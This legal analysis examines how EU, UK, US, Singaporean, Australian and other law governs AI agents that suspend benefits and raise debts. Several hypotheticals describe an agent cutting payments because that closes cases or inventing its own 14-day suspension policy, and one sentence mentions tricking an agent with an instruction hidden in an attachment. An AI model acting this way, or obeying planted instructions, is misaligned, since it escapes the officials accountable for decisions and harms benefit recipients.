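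For agents that make automated decisions, the AEPD restates the conditions, safeguards and information duties in Article 22 and related provisions. It does not discuss *SCHUFA* there, or consider when an intermediate finding counts as a decision. Its practical advice does cover intermediate steps. It warns that an agent might send a database a badly written query, treat an incomplete answer as complete and then carry out the wrong tasks. It suggests automatic checks on partial decisions at the points where errors could build up. For the benefits agent, the obvious places for these checks are the match and the estimate, whether or not a court would call either one a decision.

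The AEPD also advises controllers to require human approval before sensitive actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, so step 5 would need approval as well as the more dramatic steps. This is close to the advice in the Canadian guide on agents. For a reviewer's involvement to be effective, the AEPD looks at authority to change the outcome, training, independence from pressure, diligence, and enough time and information for each decision. (Whether people can do this across an agent's many steps is a separate matter.)

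The benefits agent as described would break the "Rule of 2", a security rule in the same guidance. Under this rule, an agent should never combine processing unchecked input, access to sensitive information and the power to act automatically, unless a human supervises it. The benefits agent reads replies from the public, holds tax records and can stop payments. The agency could remove any one of the three, and having a person check suspensions and debts would probably be the least disruptive option.

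The AEPD describes its guidelines as an introduction and does not assess any particular use of an agent in them. The guidelines are not binding, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain. Under Spanish law, it can declare that a public body has broken the rules and order corrections, but it cannot fine that body.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which such decisions are allowed. It would also have allowed a solely automated decision to count as necessary under the contract exception even if a person could have made it just as well.

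The proposal left the exception for decisions authorised by law largely unchanged, so the benefits agency would still have needed a statute with safeguards. Supporters could also point out that the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, and that the new text only made this clearer. But a list of permissions is easier to extend later than exceptions to a right, and a person who can rely on a right has a simpler case to make.

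The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted to keep the ban in principle and a real test of necessity for contracts. Their most prominent objection was to a different change, which would redefine personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Supervisor said this change "would significantly narrow" the concept.

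National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had similar doubts. They received a first compromise text, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. The digital rights network EDRi then welcomed the removal of several of the Commission's changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), these appeared to include the change to "the architecture of Article 22".

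The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document of 17 April, explains the second text from the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings. At the request of several governments, the second text kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the rights-based wording. The Commission's point about contracts remained only as a clarification in a recital that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make that decision. This would help companies but change little for public bodies that rely on statute.

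The Council presidency went through five compromise texts between January and June, according to the Council of the EU. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reported in the German news article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. Article 22 applies in its original form until they finish.

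### The UK's replacement

The UK's more permissive regime, in Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR, has applied since February 2026.

The UK's Article 22A sets out in statute a test that the EU leaves to guidelines. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. On the facts of *SCHUFA*, a UK court can ask whether the bank employee who followed the score contributed anything, without having to decide whether the score was itself a decision. *SCHUFA* does not bind UK courts, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account.

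The remaining ban, in Article 22B, mainly concerns decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. Such a decision is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if it serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the agent reads about the recipient's hospital stay, its decision would therefore move from the permissive part of the UK regime into the restricted part, perhaps without anyone at the agency noticing. The agency would know in advance what data a fixed program will use, but it finds out only case by case what an agent that reads letters will use.

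For every significant decision that is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These individual rights give the person much more than a disclosure in an Australian privacy policy does. But the article sets no deadlines. Under the previous UK law, a public body that relied on legal authorisation had to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then had a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision that was not solely automated.

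| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| What a benefits agency needs | A law that authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards | Ordinary legal power to act, plus the four safeguards |
| Human involvement | Not defined in the article; guidelines require authority and competence | Must be "meaningful", taking profiling into account |
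| Status of a score or estimate | Can be a decision if someone draws strongly on it | Counts towards whether the final decision had meaningful human involvement |
| Changing the rules | The EU must amend the GDPR | A minister can make regulations, with parliament's approval |

The last row refers to Article 22D, which lets a minister make regulations specifying cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. The regulations could confirm that watching a dashboard is not meaningful involvement, or that suspending a benefit always has a similarly significant effect. They could also exclude some cases from the regime, such as suspensions of less than two weeks. Parliament would have to approve the regulations but could not amend them.

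In the benefits example, the UK agency would need the four safeguards at steps 6 and 7, and probably at step 8. Data protection law would not require a specific statute on automation, but the agency would still need the legal power to make the decision. Article 22C does not clearly require the agency to offer human intervention before it stops the money. A recipient could lose her payment on Monday, request a human review on Tuesday and wait weeks for it, and the agency could still say that it had the required safeguards in place. The agency's general duty to process data fairly might help her, but a fixed deadline for the human review would help more.

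UK police have parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018. The police can omit the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. These rules can also apply to government departments when they investigate crimes, so a benefits department's fraud team could be subject to them.

In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published the report on agentic AI that Lewis Silkin summarised. Like the AEPD, the ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. It expects automated decision-making to increase as agents take on more complex tasks, and warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly or let it use more data than it needs. It also mentions the risk that an agent will unintentionally use or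 infer sensitive data, which matters more now that Article 22B's restrictions depend on whether a decision uses such data. The report sets out the ICO's early thinking and is not formal guidance.

The ICO committed in June 2025 to a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM, and was still preparing it when the agentic report came out. A minister must first make regulations requiring the code. The ICO then drafts it, a panel that includes people likely to be affected considers the draft, and the final version goes before parliament. Breaking the code would not in itself be unlawful, but courts and tribunals would have to take the code into account where relevant. If the code set a time limit for a person to look at a suspended payment, a recipient could rely on that in court.

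## Do rules on AI systems and uses fit agents better than rules on decisions?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only where someone can identify a decision. Lawmakers can instead attach duties to a system and its intended use, whether or not a particular output counts as a decision. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and the US government's policy on its own use of AI partly does too. For the benefits agent, this approach settles many of the arguments about which steps count as decisions, but it gives the recipient far fewer rights that she can enforce herself.

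### What makes a benefits system high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, and an annex lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One entry covers AI intended for use by public authorities, or contractors acting for them, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. An agency that buys the benefits agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

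The word "reclaim" plainly covers the debt at step 7. Suspension is not on the list, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read the four verbs as covering every kind of decision to grant or deny a benefit. In one of their examples, a tool that checks benefit applications for irregularities and flags some for investigation is high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. By the same reasoning, step 1, where the agent detects a mismatch, would be high-risk on its own. Article 22 is unlikely to apply to such an early step.

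Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the AI Act's high-risk list, because the system's purpose is the same whoever signs the debt. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk label. Under Article 22, by contrast, an agency may be able to take a debt outside the ban by giving an officer a real say in the decision.

The entry has two gaps. First, it covers only AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Robodebt used a formula written by people, so it would almost certainly have fallen outside the Act, although Article 22 would have applied to it. Second, the entry covers only essential benefits. Unemployment, family and housing benefits qualify, but the Commission excludes tax remission because it is not a benefit as such. A government that supports families through tax relief could therefore use much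 the same agent to recover money from them without being covered by the entry.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider can exempt a listed system that does only minor work. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
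- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The four exemptions exist because exempt systems are thought not to materially influence the outcome. The Commission wants all four read narrowly. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility cannot. A system that translates an application is also exempt.

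No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling here has the same meaning as in the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. If each step of the benefits agent were a separate AI tool, the two tests would probably give these results:

| Step | Minor enough to be exempt? | Profiling? |
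|---|---|---|
| 1. Notices a mismatch | No, it singles people out for scrutiny | Probably, if it judges how reliable a declaration is |
| 2. Fetches tax records | Yes, searching is a preparatory task | No |
| 3. Matches the records | Arguable: linking files is preparatory, but a wrong link changes the outcome | Probably not |
| 4. Estimates income | No, it evaluates the case | Yes, it assesses someone's economic situation |
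| 5. Writes to the recipient | Perhaps, if the letter and deadline are standard | Not usually |
| 6. Suspends payment | No | Not if it only checks for a reply |
| 7. Raises a debt | No, reclaiming benefits is a listed use | Yes, if it also makes the estimate |
| 8. Refers the debt | Perhaps, if it refers every unpaid debt | Yes, if it predicts who will pay |

The benefits agent is one system, though, and the estimate at step 4 is enough to rule out an exemption for all of it. Splitting the agent into components would not help much. The Commission treats AI components that jointly have a material influence on a decision about someone as a single system, and it expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of a case. The record matcher at step 3 does not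 qualify because its output determines whose income the agent estimates. Splitting an agent up is more likely to work under Australia's privacy duty.

The draft guidelines give the clearest official answer so far to the problem of small steps that add up. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called it "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agentic systems. But even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

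The provider decides whether the exemption applies, so an agency that built its own agent would be judging its own project. The provider must write down its reasons, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments to the Act shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can demand the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A mistake is more serious here than under Canada's impact levels, because an exempt system in the EU is exempt from all the high-risk duties, while a low score in Canada still leaves some safeguards in place.

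### Agents with no fixed purpose

The classification depends on the "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That suits a tool built to score loan applications, but an office agent that can search files, write letters and update databases has no single purpose, and its provider may never have considered its use in benefits work.

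The Commission determines a system's purpose by looking at everything the provider says about it. If the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. For example, a supplier that promoted its agent for government casework probably could not exclude decisions about welfare benefits in its terms of service alone.

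If the supplier does clearly exclude such uses and the agency connects the agent to the payment system anyway, the agency has changed the intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider. These include managing risks throughout the system's life, preparing technical documentation, building in automatic logs and showing that the system is accurate enough. An agency could easily take on these duties by accident, because setting up an agent mostly means writing instructions and granting access, which few officials would think of as manufacturing a regulated product.

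The Act works less well when an agent is used for a purpose that nobody chose. An agency might assign an agent to clear a backlog of letters about income and give it broad access to the case system. The agent might then start reducing payments because that closes cases. Neither the supplier nor the agency intended it to reduce payments, so it was never formally high-risk. Withholding write access to the payment system would have prevented this, but the high-risk duties that might have led someone to check that access did not apply.

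The European Commission's page of official answers, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, does not treat agents as a separate category. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, with some form of interface, count as an AI system. It calls these views "only preliminary". MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that initial views from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. There is little doubt that the benefits agent qualifies, because it reads records, makes inferences from them and acts on the results.

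### What the agency must do, and when

Once the agent is high-risk, the agency has duties as its deployer under Article 26 of the Act. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where it controls the input data, that data must be relevant to the purpose, a requirement that applies directly to using annual tax totals for a fortnightly benefit. It must monitor the agent, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use in the EU database.

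If the agency controls the agent's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Six months is short for benefit debts, which can concern earnings from several years earlier. An agency that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show how its agent had matched a record.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must complete before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The agency has to describe:

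- the process in which it will use the agent;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the agent is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those people may suffer;
- how people will oversee the agent;
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The first item matters most for an agent because it concerns a process rather than a single decision. An accurate description would cover the process from the data match to the debt collector, and the list of harms would have to include missed rent after step 6. The agency sends the results to the national authority and puts a summary in the EU database. But the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the agent starts work, so a poor assessment may be discovered only later.

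None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move their start date for listed uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

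Existing systems get longer to comply. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside these rules unless their design changes significantly, but that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched the benefits agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without a fundamental rights impact assessment, unless it significantly changed the agent's design. A new language model or a link to the debt collector's system might well count as a significant change, so agents may come under the rules sooner than older software that nobody changes.

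Since August 2026, one part of the Act has required providers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the recipient can reply to the letter at step 5 and get an answer from the agent, she should learn that no official wrote the answer.

### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025), known as M-25-21, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Russell Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for "decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as access to government services.

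Because of the word "actions", the agency does not have to settle whether a suspension or a referral to a collector is formally a decision. The memorandum also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including determining whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit, detecting fraudulent use of government services, and deciding penalties connected with benefits. Steps 4, 6 and 7 fit these categories well, and so does step 1 if the agent is looking for fraud.

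"Principal basis" is a harder test for the steps in between. Under a footnote in the memorandum, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself if its output is not a principal basis for the result. An agency might argue that the record match falls into this category. The requirements also apply only to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system. If the agent passed its estimate to an ordinary fixed-rule program that raised the debt, the memorandum would not cover that program. The EU guidelines combine linked AI components, but they also do not treat ordinary software as AI.

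For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions;
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review;
3. monitor it for harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
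7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had a year to document their compliance. An agency must stop using the AI functions of any system that does not comply, which is a strong sanction on paper. A named person must also sign to accept the risk, so it is harder for offices to lose track of who is responsible.

The exceptions are wide, however. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following that practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary with reasons, and recertify the waiver every year. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. A busy benefits agency could plausibly argue that human review of every suspension would impede its operations.

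Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt in and out "when possible". Canada's directive, by contrast, covers any pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients. A pilot of the benefits agent in one city could stop real people's payments, and few people would opt in to an investigation into whether they owe money.

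M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compared the two and warned of fragmented governance, with uneven protection for the people AI affects most. Another weakness is that the White House can replace such a memorandum without asking Congress, as the short life of the earlier one shows. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, as a footnote makes explicit, so a recipient could not sue because the agency had skipped the required tests. She would have to rely on other law, such as *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state ends their payments.

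### Rules built around permissions

Singapore's guidance starts from what an agent can do. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly.

Most of the control over an agent comes from steps taken before launch. An organisation first considers what data the agent can see, which systems it can change, and whether people can reverse its actions. It then restricts the agent's tools and access and sets checkpoints where a person must approve an action, much as the Canadian guide on agents advises.

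Restricting access avoids the problem of the agent with no fixed purpose. An office agent without write access to the payment system cannot start reducing benefits, whatever its supplier intended and however it interprets its instructions. Restricting access does less to prevent errors that need no dangerous permission. A wrong match at step 3 can happen with only read access, and the person who approves the debt may see nothing unusual in it. The framework is also voluntary, so a benefits agency could ignore it without breaking any rule.

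### Early control or a right to enforce

Rules on AI systems have the clearest advantage when errors repeat. If the benefits agent tends to confuse people with similar names, the AI Act would require its provider to look for that kind of failure before launch, and fixing it once would protect everyone. Under rules on decisions, each recipient may have to discover the error and contest her own debt, as people did under Robodebt.

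Once the wrong debt exists, rules on decisions help the recipient more than rules on AI systems. She can complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act, but that authority makes the system comply and does not decide whether she owes the money. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain the system's documents through that authority. This may help them find a pattern, but it does not restore anyone's payment. The Act does give individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR helps the recipient more directly, because she can argue that the agency had no power to make the decision automatically, or that it failed to provide the human intervention the law required.

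The other main drawback is that organisations classify their own systems. Agencies also interpret Article 22 themselves at first, but a person who disagrees can take the agency to court over her own case. Someone who suspects that a system should have been classified as high-risk usually knows far less about it than the organisation that classified it. Public registers reduce that gap a little. Fines may not deter public bodies much, since each EU country decides how far they apply to its own authorities.

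In the EU, an agency must follow both the rules on AI systems and uses and the rules on decisions. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, and the Commission stresses that classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. The benefits agent could pass every test for accuracy, logging and oversight and still have no legal power to suspend a payment if no statute authorises a solely automated decision.

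## Who lawfully decides when an agent acts, and may it exercise discretion?

Statutes normally give a power to a named office-holder, so an agency whose AI agent suspends a payment or raises a debt must be able to identify whose decision it was. Many statutes address this by treating a computer's decision as the office-holder's own. That works well for a program whose rules an official has approved, but less well for an agent that works out its own steps. Discretion adds a further difficulty because whoever holds it is supposed to weigh the individual case.

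### Delegation and the Carltona principle

Department heads cannot personally decide millions of benefit claims, so most delegate. Where a statute permits it, they sign a document that gives the power to other people, usually whoever holds certain positions. Each delegate then decides in their own right and normally cannot pass the power on.

Decision-making power is hard to delegate to an AI agent. Delegation provisions typically refer to persons, officers or employees, and an agent holds no position, owes no legal duties and cannot be dismissed. The agency could instead delegate the power to an official who runs the agent, but that official would then have to make each decision, which is the work the agency wanted the agent to do.

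British ministers can also act through officials without any formal delegation. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer objected that a civil servant rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory in wartime. The Court of Appeal held that such an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that government could not function if ministers had to do everything themselves, and that parliament can hold the minister to account for what officials do, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior. Australian courts accept a similar principle.

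The practical reason applies at least as strongly to software, since a large benefits department could hardly manage without it. The constitutional reason applies in part, because a minister can answer for choosing a bad system as well as for choosing an inexperienced official. But Lord Greene was describing "responsible officials", who should know the law, notice when a case looks odd and refuse to go on if something is wrong. English courts do not appear to have decided whether a computer can take the place of such an official.

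In the UK, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions on benefits. If *Carltona* already covered computers, those words would have been unnecessary, although parliaments sometimes legislate just to remove doubt.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025) that software fits awkwardly into English public law because that law developed around decisions by individual human administrators, without a concept of the state as a single legal actor. He takes "some hope" from the fact that judges later adapted the law to large bureaucracies, but he thinks automation presents more acute difficulties than bureaucracy did.

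### What a deeming provision does

Australia has dealt with the problem mainly through deeming provisions. The one for social security is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, reproduced in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024). It lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for the use of computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

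A recipient therefore cannot defeat a debt merely by showing that no human raised it, but she can challenge the named official's decision on the same grounds as any other. The provision only supplies a decision-maker, so it could not make Robodebt's averaged debts lawful.

Jobberns and Guihot counted 35 federal Acts with provisions of this kind, in fields from patents to migration, and found that parliament had passed most of them with little or no debate. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cite an official count of 46 separate provisions by 2024. Most do not distinguish between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions. Yet in 2004 the Administrative Review Council, then the government's adviser on administrative law, recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved.

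Section 6A came from a 2001 bill about recovering debts. The government's example was a program that automatically deducts what someone owes from their benefit payments. The legal fiction is close to the truth for such a program, because officials choose the rate of deduction, somebody can check it against the statute, and the computer applies it to each case.

Agents make it harder to treat a computer's decision as the Secretary's. Suppose the benefits agency tells its agent to find and correct overpayments, and the agent finds that people who reply late to one letter often don't reply to the next. It starts suspending their payments after 14 days instead of the usual 28. In effect, the agency now has a policy on late repliers that no official proposed, considered or approved. Section 6A would make each suspension the Secretary's decision, even though the Secretary has never heard of the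 policy.

A decision isn't unlawful merely because the minister didn't foresee the reasoning behind it. *Carltona* has never required ministers to foresee how each official will reason. But when an official reasons in an unexpected way, at least one person with authority has thought about that reasoning and can be asked to explain it, and there is no such person for the agent's 14-day practice.

Section 6A does not make clear what "control" means. It could mean only that the Secretary can limit the agent and switch it off. The benefits agency would pass that test, because its staff watch the agent and can intervene. It could also mean control over the grounds on which the agent decides, a test the agency would probably fail. The section also covers only decisions made under the Secretary's arrangement. If the arrangement specified suspension after 28 days, a suspension after 14 days arguably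 falls outside it and is nobody's decision. If the arrangement required only that the agent correct overpayments, almost anything the agent does would fall within it. A vague arrangement would therefore give an agency more legal protection than a careful one, which seems the wrong incentive.

### Pintarich and the mental process

Where no deeming provision applies, an Australian court has to ask whether a machine's output is a decision. The leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), concerned a much simpler technology than an agent.

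Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and had asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered details into a computer system that produced letters from a template. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including an estimated interest charge. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him he still owed interest. The officer had not checked the letter before it went out and had never decided to waive the charge.

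Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court, Moshinsky and Derrington, found for the tax office. In their view, a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but it did not express a conclusion that anyone had reached. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented, noting that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, often with no human involvement until someone sought review. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote. The man who received the letter took it for a decision and acted on it. Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if a public body could disown such a letter because what its officer had in mind differed from what the letter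 conveyed.

If no deeming provision covered the benefits agent, the majority's test would cause trouble at both step 6 and step 7. Nobody reaches a conclusion about the recipient before her payment stops or before the debt appears on her account. She could argue that the agency never lawfully suspended anything and owes her the arrears. But she might also find that she has no "decision" to take to a tribunal. (Which of the agent's acts a court will review is a separate question.)

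The agency might argue that the mental process happened earlier, when officials set up the agent. That is plausible for a fixed rule. If officials concluded that everyone who ignores a letter for 28 days should have their payments suspended, the computer only carries out their conclusion. The argument doesn't work for the 14-day practice, because nobody reached any conclusion about that.

With section 6A in force, both steps should count as decisions of the Secretary despite *Pintarich*. The section refers to "a decision made by the operation of a computer program", which would be meaningless if only a human mind could make a decision. According to a note to the parallel provision for family payments, "decision" there covers doing any act or thing, so it might even extend to the letter at step 5.

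Under Kerr's approach, the suspension and the debt would be decisions with or without a deeming provision, because they look like decisions and have the effects of decisions. His approach also protects the recipient when the agent errs in her favour. Suppose she answers the letter at step 5 and the agent replies that it has closed her file and she owes nothing. Kerr would hold the agency to that reply, whereas under the majority's test an agency without a deeming provision could later say that nobody had decided this, and start again.

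His approach has a drawback, though. Some people will trick an agent into writing that it has cancelled their debt, perhaps by hiding an instruction in an attachment. The majority's test would let the agency ignore that letter. A better solution may be to treat the agent's letter as a decision and give the agency an express power to correct it, with protection for people who relied on it honestly, like Pintarich, who had borrowed the money he paid.

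### Discretion at steps 6 and 7

The suspension at step 6 usually involves more discretion than the debt at step 7, even though the debt looks more serious. Benefits laws tend to provide that an agency "may" suspend payment when someone fails to respond, which leaves the agency to consider why they didn't respond and how losing the income would affect them. Whether someone was overpaid is mainly a matter of fact and arithmetic, and the agency exercises discretion afterwards, when it decides whether to recover the money. In Australia, for example, the Secretary may waive a debt in special circumstances.

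A rule against automating discretion would therefore restrict the agent most at step 6. Germany, France and Finland all limit what a computer may decide without a person, but their limits differ.

Germany has the clearest rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a public body to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether an open-ended condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. The section covers only fully automated acts, so an official who actually decides may still use software to prepare the decision.

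Most German social benefits, however, come under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which permits full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The section doesn't mention discretion, but the need for it would normally be such a reason. The authority must also take account of important facts that the person has supplied and the automated process would miss. If the recipient had written that she was in hospital, an authority using a program that checked only whether a form had arrived would break this rule. Using an agent that read her letter might satisfy the rule, but the letter could well be a reason to bring in an official.

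France does not exclude discretion as such. Decision 2018-765 DC, in which its Constitutional Council restricted self-revising algorithms, also matters for agents that never revise their rules. The Council upheld the law because public bodies would still assess each case under rules and criteria they had defined in advance, and so would not abandon their rule-making power. If an agent's instructions leave it to work out what counts as a good excuse for not responding, the agency hasn't defined the criteria in advance, and the Council's reason for accepting automation no longer applies.

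Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In both cases, the decision must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand from the applicable law. When it proposed the law, the Finnish government said that systems that learn their own rules would not qualify.

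The Finnish alternative suits the benefits example quite well. An official could read the recipient's reply and decide whether her explanation was good enough. The system could then calculate and issue the debt. The agent could not choose its own grounds for a suspension, even sensible ones.

All of these laws date from a time when automation in government mostly meant rigid rules. A rigid program cannot exercise discretion, because it cannot take account of anything its programmers did not anticipate. This objection is weaker against an agent, which can read an unusual letter and respond to its contents. Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute, argue that even sophisticated AI relies on patterns in data and can rarely offer a "nuanced assessment of individual circumstances". By late 2026 this is the less convincing part of their case. The stronger argument is that Parliament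 gave the power to decide to an office-holder, and an agent does not acquire that power by being good at making the decision.

### Australia's disability insurance law

Australia has now gone further than any of these countries, at least on paper. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's cost and combat fraud. The bill includes a part on automation that expressly covers discretion, the opposite of the limit in Kate Chaney's bill.

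Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and it received Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. It is now Act No. 66 of 2026, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force. The automation part took effect on 27 August, the seventh day after assent.

The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the bill as it reached the Senate. The chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency may arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action", which covers making a decision or part of one, exercising a power, and doing related things such as giving notice. The action may involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Whatever the program does counts as the chief executive's own action for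 all purposes. If the result is not "correct or preferable", the chief executive may replace it and backdate the replacement as far as the day of the original action.

This deeming provision is fuller than section 6A. The arrangement must be in writing, and the government expects it to identify the provisions involved and the officials who would ordinarily do the work. The chief executive cannot delegate the power to set up the arrangement.

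The power is also narrower than the word "discretion" suggests, because a program can make an evaluative decision only after the chief executive issues a "standard operating procedure instrument". The instrument lists particular circumstances and the answer that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to establish whether they exist, and a person decides any case that doesn't fit. In the memorandum's example, the program could automatically approve a claim for low-cost equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan.

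The chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for everyone whose circumstances are on the list, so the program does not weigh anything. A court might ordinarily call that fettering the discretion, but the new law authorises it where the chief executive is satisfied that the answer should always be the same. The outcome is closer to Finland's processing rules than the bold wording implies. The main difference is that Finland excludes matters that need individual consideration, while in Australia the chief executive judges which parts of a discretion do not need it.

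An agent that decided for itself how much weight to give a participant's letter would not meet these conditions. But the test of objectivity depends partly on what a computer program can establish, and that keeps changing. A fixed program cannot tell from a doctor's letter whether someone's condition has recently got worse, but a language model can give an answer, usually a sensible one. A future chief executive might therefore list "a recent deterioration" as an objective circumstance, which would move much of the judgement from the official to the model without any change in the law.

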